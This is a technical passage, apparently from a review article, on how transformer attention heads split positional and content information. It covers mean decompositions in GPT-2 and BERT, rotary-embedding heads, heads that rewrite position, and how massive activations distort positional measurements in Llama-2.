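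A content match can lead from the second "Ada" to "Lovelace", even though they are different words. The usual explanation involves two heads. One in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and copies information about "Ada" into the hidden state of "Lovelace". The mean decomposition assigns that information to the non-positional part because it varies between texts. A later head can then match the second "Ada" with the copied information, so its content–content term depends on what the earlier, positional head did. Song and Zhong conclude that induction heads match token information and do not rely on memorised distances.

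These plots show selected examples, and the dominant term in each is judged by eye. Counting how often each term dominates across all heads would need a measure of the term's size. Its variation across keys would be a better measure than its average, since a term that is equally large for every key doesn't change the attention weights. For BLOOM, the expansion also needs a fifth term for ALiBi's distance penalty, which is added directly to the score and doesn't pass through the hidden states.

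Independent researchers did a related analysis of every head in GPT-2 small. They averaged the keys at each position over about 500 texts and took the softmax of a query's inner products with these averages. The result, which they call a positional kernel, is roughly how the head would distribute its attention if every position held the same content. The kernels fall into three types: local (concentrated on the last few tokens), slowly declining with distance, and almost uniform. In the first layer, three of the twelve heads have local kernels, seven have slowly declining ones and two have almost uniform ones. Three known induction heads in a later layer have nearly uniform kernels, which agrees with Song and Zhong's finding that such heads rely on content.

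Kernels also show how a head can combine position with content. Three first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token, but two of them give more weight to nearby copies, while the third weights all copies almost equally, wherever they appear in the text. The kernels hardly change between queries, so the content–position term seems to be small in most heads. This method assumes that average content is the same at every position, and the researchers expect it to be less exact in later layers, where hidden states may encode things like the number of the current sentence.

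### What the weight matrices look like

The weights themselves provide a second kind of evidence. Song and Zhong find that in many heads of GPT-2 and BERT, W has roughly the form

W = V L Vᵀ + D + noise

The columns of V are the leading directions of the positional means, L is a small matrix that acts only on those directions, and D is diagonal. This structure was found by separating the diagonal of W from the rest, rotating the rest so that the positional directions came first, and setting small entries to zero. In many heads, the remaining large entries were concentrated among the first 20 or so directions. In GPT-2, a 20 by 20 block has only 0.07% of the entries of W, so large entries spread evenly across W would not be concentrated there. It would still be worth repeating the rotation with the leading directions of the content, to check that the block is specific to position and not just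 to directions in which hidden states vary a lot.

In the ideal case, D is a multiple of the identity matrix, b·I, and every hidden state is t + c, with t inside the positional directions and c at right angles to all of them. The score is then

tᵀ(L̃ + b·I)t' + b·cᵀc', with L̃ = V L Vᵀ

The cross terms are zero. L̃ maps c to zero because c has no component along the columns of V, and b·I contributes only b times the inner product of t and c, which is also zero. Such a head would handle position through L and compare content by a plain inner product, which is largest for tokens with similar content.

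Real heads can only approximate this. Any hidden state can be split into a part t inside the positional directions and a part c outside them. But t is purely positional only if no content, including token identity, lies inside those directions, and the low cosines between positional means and context means don't guarantee that.

The "noise" term must also have structure. A GPT-2 head has keys of length 64, so W has rank at most 64, whereas a diagonal without zeros has rank 768. The low-rank part has rank at most 20, so the "noise" must cancel the diagonal in at least 684 dimensions. A head can therefore compare content vectors only through their projections onto 64 directions. Random projections of that size preserve inner products to within about an eighth of the product of the two lengths. A visible diagonal is thus compatible with rough matching of content, but not with the exact inner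 product of the ideal case.

### A theorem about factorisation

Attention weights are exponentials of scores, so a sum of four terms in the score becomes a product of four factors in the weight, however the hidden states are split. But all four factors involve the same W, so changing W to adjust one could disturb the others. Song and Zhong's second theorem gives conditions under which each factor can have its own matrix.

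Take one set of content vectors and one set of position vectors, all of length at most one. Let ε be the incoherence, here the largest absolute inner product between a vector from one set and a vector from the other. Each query-side and key-side hidden state is the sum of a content vector c and a position vector t from these sets, possibly shortened or reversed. W is the sum of four matrices. W_cc is built from a few products of content vectors with content vectors, W_ct from products of content vectors with position vectors, and so on. With K_W(x, x') = exp(xᵀWx'), the theorem states that

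K_W(x, x') = (1 + O(ε)) · K_Wcc(c, c') · K_Wct(c, t') · K_Wtc(t, c') · K_Wtt(t, t')

The proof bounds the leakage between the factors. For instance, W_cc is a sum of terms a·uvᵀ, where u and v are content vectors and a is at most one in size. Its leakage for a content vector c and a position vector t' is the sum of a(u·c)(v·t'). The dot product v·t' is at most ε because it pairs a content vector with a position vector, so the leakage over n terms is at most nε.

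The theorem shows that a head can set the four interactions almost independently. Position and content can still interact, because the cross factors remain in the formula. Training could switch these factors off or give them a function.

The size of the error in practice depends on the constant hidden in O(ε). Leakage from all four matrices adds up to at most about 8nε in the score, where n is the number of terms per matrix. With ε = 0.05, an attention weight could be off by a factor of 1.5 in the worst case with one term per matrix, and by a factor of nearly 8 with five. Typical errors should be much smaller, because the leaks would rarely all have the same sign. However, 0.05 is probably GPT-2's average cosine, and the theorem requires the maximum, which would be larger.

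A second part of the theorem allows random noise in the matrices. The probability that the formula still holds is at least one minus a term proportional to N·exp(−ε²d), where N is the number of pairs of content and position vectors. For d = 768 and ε = 0.05, the exponential is about 0.15, so the guarantee is useless with millions of pairs. It becomes useful when ε is about 0.19, but a larger ε allows larger errors.

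Song and Zhong offer the theorem as a preliminary answer to why incoherence emerges. It shows that a head can treat position and content separately if they are nearly orthogonal. But the theorem assumes incoherence and doesn't model training, so it cannot show that training produces incoherence. High-dimensional vectors are nearly orthogonal by chance anyway. One could test whether separate treatment matters by training models with position and content forced to overlap to different degrees, then comparing how well the models predict text.

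### Does smoothness make attention local?

Many heads attend mostly to nearby tokens. The usual explanation is that nearby words are the most useful for prediction. Song and Zhong propose another, based on the positional means, which change gradually with position. The position–position term, computed from these means and W, therefore also changes gradually, and it often dominates the attention score. If the score is highest at the current position, it is then nearly as high at the positions just before it, so the head attends locally.

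The measurements support the smoothness of the position–position term. In GPT-2, the ten slowest waves account for 99.9% of the sum of squared entries in the term's table. They account for 91.2% in the table of full scores, but by Song and Zhong's formula, 84.0 percentage points of that come from the constant wave. This wave adds the same number to every score, so it doesn't change the softmax output. The rest of the ten slowest waves cover 7.2 of the remaining 16 percentage points, or less than half.

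The weak step is the condition that the score peaks at the current position, which smoothness doesn't imply. Reversing the sign of W leaves the table just as smooth but turns the peak into a trough. Song and Zhong therefore checked the condition in GPT-2. They found that in more than 43% of heads, mostly in the early layers, the positional score is highest at the current position for more than 80% of positions. The condition is common, but over half of the heads don't meet this standard.

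For this check, Song and Zhong added the global mean back to the positional means because it helped to satisfy the condition. This introduces the term μᵀW pos_s, which depends only on the key's position. Under a causal mask, any score that rises with s alone peaks at the current position for every query, so a head can pass the test even if its score doesn't depend on the query's position. Some of the 43% may be heads of this kind. They would still attend more to recent tokens, but because they favor late positions and the mask excludes tokens after the query.

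Smoothness can also make it harder for a head to attend locally. The fastest of the ten slow waves has a wavelength of about 114 tokens, so it falls by less than 4% of its amplitude over five tokens. To give a token five places back half the weight of the current one, the score must drop by 0.69, which requires an amplitude of about 18. Slower waves would need even larger amplitudes. A head that attends only to the last few tokens must therefore produce very large scores or amplify the small, faster components of the positional means. The smooth curve explains gradual changes in attention with position better than it explains the narrow focus of some heads.

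### The expansion with rotations

A rotary model rotates queries and keys before comparing them, so W is no longer fixed. The score is

h_tᵀ W(s − t) h_s, with W(s − t) = W_q R(s − t) W_kᵀ / √dₖ

The same four terms appear, each with W(s − t) in the middle. The content–content term now depends on the distance between the tokens as well as on their content, so a head can attend more to nearby tokens even if all positional means are zero.

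The global mean μ also matters much more in a rotary model than in GPT-2, where μᵀWμ is a constant that the softmax cancels. The corresponding rotary term, μᵀW(s − t)μ, varies with the offset but is the same for every text, so it can provide a purely positional preference that an expansion with μ set to zero would miss.

This term is large in practice. *TriAttention* (2026) examines queries and keys before the rotation and finds them tightly clustered around non-zero averages. It measures the clustering by the length of the average vector divided by the average length. In about 90% of the heads of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, this ratio is above 0.95. If all the vectors in a head were equally long, the average would then account for at least 90% of their squared length. Replacing every query and key by its average turns the score into a sum of cosines of the offset:

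Σ_r |q̄_r| |k̄_r| cos(θ_r(t − s) + φ_r)

The index r runs over the rotating pairs of coordinates, θ_r is the rotation speed of pair r, and φ_r is the angle between the average query and the average key in that pair. The curve from this formula has an average correlation above 0.5 with the actual scores in three models. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a quarter of the variance, so distance alone has a substantial effect, but most of the variation comes from content.

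In some heads, attention depends almost entirely on distance. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for heads in Gemma-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B that give an average of at least 10% of their attention to the token at one fixed offset. In those with offsets below five, the queries, the keys or both are almost the same for every token, with an average of over 90% of their squared length along one direction, even though the hidden states vary widely. On random tokens, most of these heads keep more than half of their usual attention to the offset. Like GPT-2's neighbour-attending heads, they attend to nearby tokens, but they can do so with the average query and key and the rotation, without a positional mean.

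Shuffling the input tokens is one way to classify rotary heads without splitting any vectors. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) calls a head positional if its attention stays at the same places after the shuffle, and symbolic if its attention moves with the tokens. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, 2025) reports that this behaviour corresponds closely to the rotation speeds a head uses, with fast pairs used for position and slow pairs for content. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) computes how strongly each head can couple to the rotation, using only the weights and without running the model. In four models, heads with weaker coupling tended to be more like induction heads (rank correlations of −0.55 to −0.74), as expected if induction relies on content.

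### A sum or a product?

Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, find that scores in rotary models are close to a sum of positional relevance and semantic importance:

score ≈ f(q, offset) + g(q, k)

They tested this mainly on a Llama model. For a fixed query, they computed a table of its scores with every key at every possible distance, including distances at which the key did not occur. They then approximated each score as the sum of one number for the distance and one for the key. This applies the mean decomposition to scores instead of hidden states. The approximation has a correlation of 0.947 with the table, so about 10% of the variance comes from interaction between distance and key. A simpler version for the real scores, with one number for each distance, one for each query and one for each key, reaches 0.865. Explicit formulas for f and g,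 derived from the rotation, reach 0.959.

Han and Ji trace the additive pattern to a few slowly rotating pairs of coordinates in which the keys are long and almost constant. Write the key in one such pair as k = k̄ + δ, where k̄ is the average key and δ is what distinguishes this token. If R is the rotation for the offset, then

q·Rk = q·Rk̄ + q·δ + q·(R − I)δ

The first term depends on the query and the offset, and the second on the query and the key. Only the third depends on both the offset and the key, and it is small if either the rotation or δ is small. A pair that takes 54,000 tokens for a full turn rotates by 0.12 radians over 1,000 tokens. If δ is also a tenth as long as k̄, the third term is at most about 1% of |q||k̄|, while the effects of offset and key can each reach 10% or more. Randomly initialised weights do not show this pattern, so Han and Ji conclude that models learn it.

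Researchers have linked the additive pattern to the models' tolerance of disordered text. On Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers, moving 5% of the tokens by up to five places lowered a Llama model's accuracy only from 42.53% to 42.34%. The additive pattern may contribute to this tolerance, but so may the redundancy of ordinary prose.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, seem to argue the opposite. They call absolute position vectors and distance penalties additive, because these add terms to the score, and rotary encoding multiplicative, because the rotation multiplies every term by a factor that depends on the offset. They write this as a single table of factors for the whole score, which is a simplification because each pair of coordinates rotates at its own speed. Their proof for the single table also relies on ordering complex numbers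 by size, which is not possible. Their main point still holds within each pair, where position enters as a factor rather than a separate term.

Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, make the coupling explicit. Each pair contributes

|q_r| |k_r| cos(θ_r(s − t) + φ_k − φ_q)

where φ_q and φ_k are the directions of the query and key in that pair. These directions depend on content and shift the offset at which the contribution is largest. A change of content can therefore change which distance a head prefers. The lengths matter too. As *You Need Better Attention Priors* (2026) points out, a rotary head can express a strong positional preference only through long or well-aligned queries and keys, whereas an added bias works at any length.

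Both groups trained small models on tasks that require position and content together, and got very different results. Gu, Chen and colleagues placed two trigger words in random sequences and asked models for the distance between them. The model with rotary encoding did best, with 92.6% accuracy, compared with 3.5% for a model without positional encoding. A second task was to count trigger words regardless of position. The rotary model scored 69.4% and the model without encoding 77.7%. A hybrid in which each head has a rotated and an unrotated part scored 88.3% on the distance task and 97.4% on the counting task.

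Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested models on finding the character at a given offset from a given character, such as three places to the left of "z". The rotary model scored only 11% on this task, while a variant in which content affects only the lengths and not the directions scored 95%. A link between content and position helps a model measure the distance between two trigger words, but this task combines any character with any offset, so a preference tied to particular characters interferes. On ordinary web text, the variant lowered perplexity only slightly, by about 1% in a model with 124 million parameters and 2.5% in one with 774 million.

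Han and Ji's result is compatible with that of Gu, Chen and colleagues, who describe the formula, while Han and Ji describe the scores that a trained model produces with it. A product of two quantities that each vary little around a large average is nearly a sum. For example, 10 × 10 is 100, and raising the first number to 10.5 adds 5 while raising the second to 10.2 adds 2. The sum is 107, and the exact product is 107.1. Rotary encoding makes strong coupling possible, but language models trained on ordinary text seem to use it sparingly. Even where the approximation is perfect, Han and Ji's f depends on the query, so a query's content can change which distances get higher scores.

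The remaining interaction may still matter more than its 10% share of the variance suggests, because the softmax turns a difference of 1 in the score into a factor of 2.7 in the weight. It may also be concentrated in a few heads. When Gu, Chen and colleagues switched off heads one at a time in their rotary model for the distance task, a single head in the first layer caused a drop of about 60% in accuracy, and the others hardly mattered. Applying the rotation to only one or two heads gave nearly full accuracy. If language models have heads like this, an average correlation over many heads would hide them. Computing the interaction share separately for each head would show whether they exist.

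## How the positional part changes from layer to layer

GPT-2 adds position vectors only once, at the input, so heads in later layers have to read position from a hidden state to which every block in between has added its own output. Different measures of how much position is left at a given layer don't have to agree. One can compare the size of the positional means with the rest of the hidden state, test whether a probe can recover the position, or test whether later blocks use it.

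### The size of the positional means

Song and Zhong measure size by the relative norm. One matrix holds the centred hidden states of a layer, one per row. A second matrix has the positional mean for the same position in each row. The relative norm is the largest singular value of the second matrix divided by that of the first. For GPT-2 on OpenWebText, it stays close to 1.0 for most of the network and then drops:

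| GPT-2 layer | 0 to 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative norm | about 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.075 |
| Relative norm squared | about 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.006 |

BERT's relative norm rises to 0.98 in the middle of the network and ends near 0.6. BLOOM's starts at 0.01 and grows.

The relative norm describes only the strongest direction, so a value of 1.0 does not mean that all the variance is positional. Suppose the positional means have a squared length of 10 along one direction, and the content has a squared length of 1 along each of 700 others. The relative norm is then exactly 1.0, although position accounts for only 10/710, or 1.4%, of the total squared length.

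The relative norm r can't exceed 1, because the total squared length of the hidden states along any direction is the sum of a positional and a non-positional part. The non-positional part can hold at most 1 − r² of the squared length along the leading positional direction, which is 2% at r = 0.99. So through layer 8, GPT-2 has one direction that is almost purely positional, and no direction of content is stronger. By layer 12, the strongest positional direction has only 0.6% of the squared length of the strongest direction overall.

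BLOOM's relative norm of 0.01 is about what sampling error alone would produce if the positional part were zero, since an error of about 1/80 of the typical spread gives roughly 0.0125. This fits the architecture, because BLOOM adds no position vector at the input. It is unclear how quickly its layers build up the positional means. Song and Zhong's table has 13 columns for BLOOM, but the model has 25 sets of hidden states, one for the input and one for each of its 24 layers. The columns could be every second set or only the first half of the network.

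### What the residual connection can't explain

GPT-2's hidden state at any layer is the sum of its input and all block outputs so far. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the same holds for the positional means:

pos_t^(ℓ) = pos_t^(0) + Σ_k a_t^(k)

Here a_t^(k) is the positional mean of the k-th block's output. As the first term suggests, position may persist simply because nothing removes the input vectors from the residual stream. If this were the only reason, the other terms would be close to zero, and the positional means would have nearly the same length and direction at every layer.

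The norm of the positional means grows about 110-fold across the layers, and Song and Zhong find that the layer-0 means are nearly orthogonal to those of later layers. After this growth, the original vectors supply less than 1% of the means' length and about 0.01% of their squared length. The blocks must be writing position into directions that the input did not use, because amplifying the existing vectors would not change their direction.

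The relative norm does not show these changes. It is about 1.0 at both layer 0 and layer 8 because the strongest direction in the hidden states grows by about the same factor as the positional means.

The curve can stay smooth even though the directions it lies along change between layers. Attention and feed-forward blocks compute continuous functions, so two positions with similar input vectors tend to get similar outputs on average. A smooth curve at the input can therefore produce smooth curves in other directions, even if no block copies the original.

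### Five heads that write position again

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) traces part of this rewriting to five attention heads in GPT-2 small, four in the second layer and one in the third.

They average differently from Song and Zhong. Instead of fixing the position, they fix the token type, meaning the vocabulary entry, such as "October", and average over its occurrences at all positions. They also apply this to the outputs of single heads and not to whole hidden states. If z is a head's output at an occurrence of type s, and z̄_s is its average output over all occurrences of s, they study the difference

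Δ = z − z̄_s

This removes the typical effect of the token's identity, which the mean decomposition leaves in the residual. Δ still contains the effects of both position and context.

Adler and colleagues found the five heads while searching for attention that depends on the particular text. For every head, they measured the average attention between pairs of token types and the average value vector of each type in about two million tokens of OpenWebText. They used these averages to predict the head's output for a given text. The prediction depends on which tokens are present but not on their order, so it can't include position. The five positional heads ranked first, second, third, fifth and seventh among GPT-2's 144 heads by how much their outputs differed from the predictions.

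A smooth function of position, made up of a line, a parabola and four pairs of sines and cosines, explains 90% to 99% of the variance of Δ in these heads. A regression on GPT-2's stored position vectors explains 61% to 67%. This gap is odd because the analysis covers only positions 8 to 191, and 184 vectors in 768 dimensions are normally linearly independent, so a linear map of them could reproduce any function of position. A penalty on large regression weights or a different sample of text might explain the gap. The lower figures are still far above the 13% or less for the second-layer heads outside the group.

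Position can also be decoded from some of the other heads. In one third-layer head outside the group, a regression predicted position with an R² (the share of variance predicted) of 0.56, compared with 0.67 for the five heads. A probe alone would have made this head look similar to the five, but the position vectors explained at most 4% of the variance in its output.

### How a head can write position from a constant token

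Three of the five heads attend more to the marker at the start of the text than to any other token at 90% to 100% of positions. Under a causal mask the marker can attend only to itself, so its value vector is the same whichever later token attends to it. These heads therefore can't be copying position from the marker.

The amount of attention to the marker varies with position. Suppose a head gives the marker 90% of its attention at position 20 and 60% at position 150. It then adds 0.9v to the hidden state at position 20 and 0.6v at position 150, so the amount of v indicates the position. In the three heads, GPT-2's position vectors predict the attention to the marker with an R² of 0.91 to 0.996. Two of the heads attend to the marker less as the text goes on, and the third attends to it more. The attention to the marker alone explains 23% to 41% of the variance of Δ. The rest of the positional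 output comes from the attention left over for nearby tokens, which also shifts with position.

The other two heads attend to ordinary tokens, whose hidden states contain their own position vectors. One mostly attends to the previous token. If it wrote the distance to that token, its output would hardly vary, yet absolute position explains 67% of the variance of its Δ. The other head attends to tokens anywhere from 0 to 161 places back. Distance explains 26% of the variance of its Δ, and the position vectors explain 66%. Adding distance to the regression on position vectors does not improve the fit. Both heads therefore appear to write absolute position.

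### New directions or a louder copy

The heads' positional outputs lie mostly outside the directions of the position vectors already in the residual stream, so the heads are not simply amplifying those vectors. Ten directions hold 99.8% of the variance of the existing vectors over the positions studied. The same ten directions hold only 0.2% to 7.1% of the variance of the positional outputs of the four second-layer heads, and 18.8% for the third-layer head. Ten random directions would hold 1.3% on average. At any one position, the cosine similarity between a head's output and the existing vector is also low, with absolute values from 0.01 to 0.18.

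The new outputs are also 0.97 to 1.9 times as long as the original position vectors. Adler and colleagues conclude that the heads write a second position code at full strength, mostly in directions that the first one does not use.

This accounts for some of the change in direction between layer 0 and later layers, but for little of the growth in length. Even if all five outputs pointed the same way and each were 1.9 times as long as the stored vectors, their sum would be only about ten times as long. Most of the 110-fold increase must come from other heads or from the feed-forward blocks, which the analysis does not cover.

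Within each head, two directions carry 97% to 98% of the positional output. The coefficient along one changes steadily with position and passes through zero mid-range, while the coefficient along the other traces an arc. The stored position vectors also form a curve, with an effective rank of 2.0 by the participation ratio, so Adler and colleagues say the heads' output has the same format as the stored vectors. The similarity is weak evidence of a shared format, because PCA gives a steady trend plus an arc for almost any gradual change.

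The heads share some of their directions. The two that attend to ordinary tokens overlap most, with 85% of one head's positional output lying in the space spanned by the other's. The overlap is smallest between the third-layer head and one of the second-layer heads that attend to the marker, which share almost no directions.

### Removing the second code

To test whether GPT-2 uses the second code, Adler and colleagues found the 20 directions that best capture the positional output of the five heads together. They then deleted those directions from the heads' outputs while the model ran, leaving the original position vectors in the residual stream.

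| Deletion | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| The 20 directions, from the five positional heads | 0.0117 |
| The same 20 directions, from second-layer heads outside the group | 0.0003 |
| 20 random directions | 0.0011 |

Prediction loss is measured in nats when it uses natural logarithms, and an increase of 0.0117 nats raises perplexity by about 1.2%. This increase is 38 times the increase from deleting the same directions from other heads, but only about 11 times the increase from deleting random directions. Both controls are rather weak, because the other heads write little position into these directions, and 20 random directions out of 768 hold on average only 2.6% of an output's squared length, while the chosen directions hold most of what these heads write. A stronger control would delete an equally large but non-positional part of some heads' output.

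The pattern of the damage supports the positional interpretation. Loss rose by 0.028 nats for tokens inside numbers and by 0.016 for tokens that start a word. It hardly changed for punctuation and fell slightly for tokens that continue a word. Attention patterns changed most in the third layer and less in later layers. GPT-2 therefore seems to use the second code soon after producing it, and the original vectors don't fully replace it. But a loss of 1.2% means that the model still performs quite well without it.

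Adler and colleagues suggest three reasons why a model might write position twice, which they label as interpretation. First, the stored vectors share directions with token content, so a later head that reads them also picks up some content, while the new directions contain little besides position. Second, each of the five heads can set the strength of its signal independently. Third, because attention weights pass through a softmax, a head can stretch some parts of the position scale and compress others. The stored vectors are fixed, so they can't do this separately for each head that reads them.

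The first of these reasons would be the easiest to check, by measuring how much token content lies in the old and new directions. In Gemma-2-2B, which uses rotary embeddings, the same search found no group of positional heads in the early layers.

### Why position fades near the output

GPT-2 scores each vocabulary item w by the inner product of its vector u_w with the final hidden state. Leaving aside the last normalisation, the positional mean changes the score of one word relative to another by

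(u_w − u_w') · pos_t

If the positional part of the final hidden state has different dot products with the vocabulary vectors of two words, the model scores one word higher than the other just because of the token's position. In a window cut at random from a long document, position alone gives almost no information about the next word. The model could keep a large positional part only in directions where the vocabulary vectors barely differ, and with 50,257 of them in 768 dimensions, there may be few such directions. The last normalisation also divides the hidden state by its overall size, so a large positional part would shrink the score differences that come from content.

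Training may therefore reduce the positional part before the output, and GPT-2's drop from 0.48 to 0.075 in the last layer is consistent with this. Even 0.075 is six times what sampling error would produce, so some of the positional part remains.

The relative norm of the positional part can fall even if no positional information is lost. A late block may cancel the positional part by adding its negative, or the blocks may add so much content that the positional part becomes small by comparison. If only the second happens, a probe should still recover position, because a regression can scale up a weak signal as long as content does not vary much along the same direction.

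*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* trained a separate probe on each layer of several causal models to predict token position. By the middle layers, the probes were about as accurate on the model without positional encoding as on the one with learned position vectors. Every model then lost a significant amount of positional information in its final layers, consistent with a 2019 result that the paper cites.

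*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) shows a sharper drop in a text encoder with absolute position embeddings. A probe predicted position with an R² of 0.99 in layers 0 and 1 and 0.82 in layer 4. In the last layer, R² was 0.24 according to the paper's table, or 0.34 according to its text. Based on a separate experiment, the paper attributes the drop at least partly to the training task of filling in masked words.

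In these models, then, the last layers dilute the position and also either cancel it or fill its directions with content. GPT-2 probably does the same, but its relative norms alone aren't enough to establish this.

BLOOM may behave differently, since its relative norm grows with depth. If the 13 columns cover the whole network, its positional means stay large in the layers where less position can be recovered with probes on other models, including one with ALiBi. But the columns may stop halfway through the network, and then we can't infer anything about the last layers from this growth. BERT also keeps a relative norm of about 0.6 in its last layer, even though it was trained to predict words, possibly because it applies another trained layer to the final hidden state before scoring the vocabulary, and that layer can remove position instead.

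Word prediction can't be the whole explanation. *P-Transformer* (2022) trained probes on the six-layer encoders of translation models. These encoders do not predict words, because a separate decoder reads their output and writes the translation. Yet probe accuracy was very high only in the first three layers and fell from the fourth to the sixth. In the models that translate whole documents, the encoder's final output contained almost no information about absolute position.

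Perhaps later layers depend less on absolute position once earlier ones have combined neighbouring words. The ablation in GPT-2 is compatible with this, since the most affected heads were in the third layer, long before the relative norm begins to fall. But the ablation covers only the second code and five heads. Deleting the full positional means from the input of one layer at a time, and measuring the loss each time, would show how far into the network GPT-2 still depends on them.

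## What the split finds in rotary decoders

GPT-2 adds a position vector at the input, so unsurprisingly, one direction in its hidden states is almost purely positional. Llama-2-7B adds no such vector. If texts are cut at random, any positional mean larger than the sampling error must therefore come from the model's layers. Song and Zhong also applied their decomposition to Llama-2-7B, and the results only partly match GPT-2's.

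### A small part along a single line

ScreeNOT detects 8 to 11 directions in Llama-2-7B's positional means, slightly fewer than in GPT-2, although the hidden states have 4,096 coordinates instead of 768. After the input layer, the relative norm is between 0.06 and 0.23, compared with about 1.0 for most of GPT-2. The strongest positional direction therefore has only 0.4% to 5% of the squared length of the strongest direction overall. Sampling error alone would give a relative norm of about 0.01, so the positional means are clearly not zero.

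The stable rank is oddly low, rounding to 1.00 in most layers. It is therefore below 1.005 in those layers, which means that one direction holds at least 99.5% of the squared length. The other seven to ten directions that ScreeNOT detects share less than 0.5%.

In a PCA plot of these means, the spread along the second component is at most a fourteenth of the spread along the first, so at equal scales the positions lie close to a line. An arch or spiral fills the frame only if the plot stretches the second component at least 14 times more than the first.

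A stable rank of 1.00 is also suspicious, because gradual change rarely produces a value this low. A random walk has a stable rank of 1.6, and GPT-2's smooth curve has one of about 2. Either Llama-2's positional means move along an almost perfectly straight line, or something very large dominates a single direction.

### How a full stop can look like a position

Massive activations are the most obvious explanation for the stable rank of 1.00 in most layers. Song and Zhong left the first token out of their averages, but LLaMA2-7B also has massive activations at the first full stop or line break, and those remain in the averages. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that massive activations appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32, which would fit a stable rank of 1.00 across most layers.

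Adding a beginning-of-text marker doesn't solve the problem. *House of Cards* (2024) shows that the spike then moves from the first word to the marker, while the first full stop still has its own spike.

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose every text has one remaining spike, with the same vector v each time, and let p_t be the share of texts in which it falls on position t. Along v, the positional mean is then |v|(p_t − 1/T). If the spikes outweigh everything else in the hidden states, the relative norm is approximately

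√(Σ_t p_t² − 1/T)

The size of the spike cancels out. The condition is easy to meet in LLaMA2-7B, where about 90% of values are smaller than 0.6. If all the ordinary values in a 512-token text had a magnitude of 0.5, their squares would add up to about 0.5 million, while the square of a single spike of 1,000 is 1 million.

If one token in 20 is a full stop or line break and the texts start at random places, the formula gives a relative norm of 0.15. It gives 0.10 for one in 40 and 0.23 for one in 10. Song and Zhong measured 0.06 to 0.23. The stable rank would be close to 1, because all the spikes lie along v.

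These artificial positional means would even look like a smooth curve, because the first full stop is most likely to come early and p_t therefore declines steadily. In the normalised Gram matrix, the first 60 or so positions would form one block and the rest another, with similarities near 1 within each block and near −1 between them. The ten slowest waves would account for about 90% of the squared entries, even though only the chance that the first sentence has just ended varies with position.

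So spikes are enough to produce both the relative norm and the stable rank. It would be easy to check whether they did. One test is to compare layers of the same model, because massive activations start at a fixed depth. In Pythia 410M, for example, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that they emerge at layer 5 whatever the input. If the stable rank drops to 1 at the layer where the spikes appear, they are the likely cause. Another test uses Llama-2-13B, which has massive activations only at the first token, so dropping that token should remove them. If the stable rank were then well above 1, that would suggest that the full stops cause the low stable rank in the smaller model.

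### Cleaning the average

The spikes have to be removed from the recorded hidden states after the model has run, because removing them during the run breaks the model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that setting LLaMA-2-7B's massive activations to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.1 to almost 9,000, while replacing them with their average values left it at 5.1. The small differences between texts in these values therefore hardly affect the model's predictions, and an analysis of position and content loses little by leaving them out.

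Owen and colleagues find the spikes with a rule from the original 2024 work, under which a model has massive activations if its largest value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median magnitude. They treat the first token separately from later tokens because the spikes differ greatly in size between the two groups. A cleaned decomposition could apply the same threshold to every token and leave out those that exceed it, which in LLaMA2-7B would be about one token per text in addition to the first. The table of hidden states would then have gaps, and squared lengths would no longer add up exactly. The standard remedy is to fit the positional and context means by least squares instead of taking plain averages.

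Leaving out the whole token is safer than deleting only the two coordinates that hold the spikes, numbers 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B. Deleting the coordinates would be simpler but may not be enough, because besides its four massive activations, the model has a fifth value of 157, nearly 800 times the median, which may well belong to the same tokens.

The necessary cleaning differs between models:

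| Model | Where massive activations occur |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | First token only |
| Llama-2-7B | First token, first full stop or line break |
| Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B | First token, punctuation, some words such as "and" or "of" |
| OLMo-2-7B | None found |

Newer models can be easier to handle. For Qwen3-4B, it may be enough to drop the first token. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that this token consistently has massive activations, even though the model has no beginning marker. These activations appear in a single layer, the seventh, and from then on the token's hidden state points in nearly the same direction for every input.

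Architecture also affects the spikes. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compares two versions of Pythia-410M, one with a gate in the attention block that can reduce the block's output. The largest value was 17,536 in the ordinary version and 378 in the gated one. Applying the mean decomposition to both versions would show how much of the measured geometry comes from the spikes.

No one appears to have published a replication of the full decomposition on a current model, with or without such cleaning. The closest follow-up is by Ning and colleagues, who plotted the hidden states of both GPT-2 and LLaMa by position. They saw geometric patterns along the sequence in LLaMa too, and unusually long vectors at the first position. But their plots do not separate the positional means from the other parts or measure their size.

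### Single coordinates that follow position

Better evidence that Llama-2 has a positional part comes from research on "lost in the middle", the tendency of language models to use information at the start or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trace part of this effect to individual coordinates of the hidden state, which they call channels.

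They ran 2,000 random strings of 1,000 tokens through each model and averaged the hidden states at each position. These averages differ from the positional means only by the global mean. They discarded the first 30 positions because the values there are huge, smoothed each channel with a 100-token window, and looked for channels that only rise or only fall along the sequence. They found such channels in most layers of models with rotary embeddings, with ALiBi and with no positional encoding. In Llama-2-7B, the average of channel 2,393 changes by roughly 2.5 over the 1,000 tokens.

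This channel is unlikely to be a by-product of massive activations, since it isn't one of the two coordinates that hold them. Leaving out 30 positions also removes most of the spikes, at least for text in which one token in 20 is a full stop or line break. The strings are random, so content can't explain the trend. But the curves are smoothed averages, so they can't show how smooth the positional part is from one token to the next.

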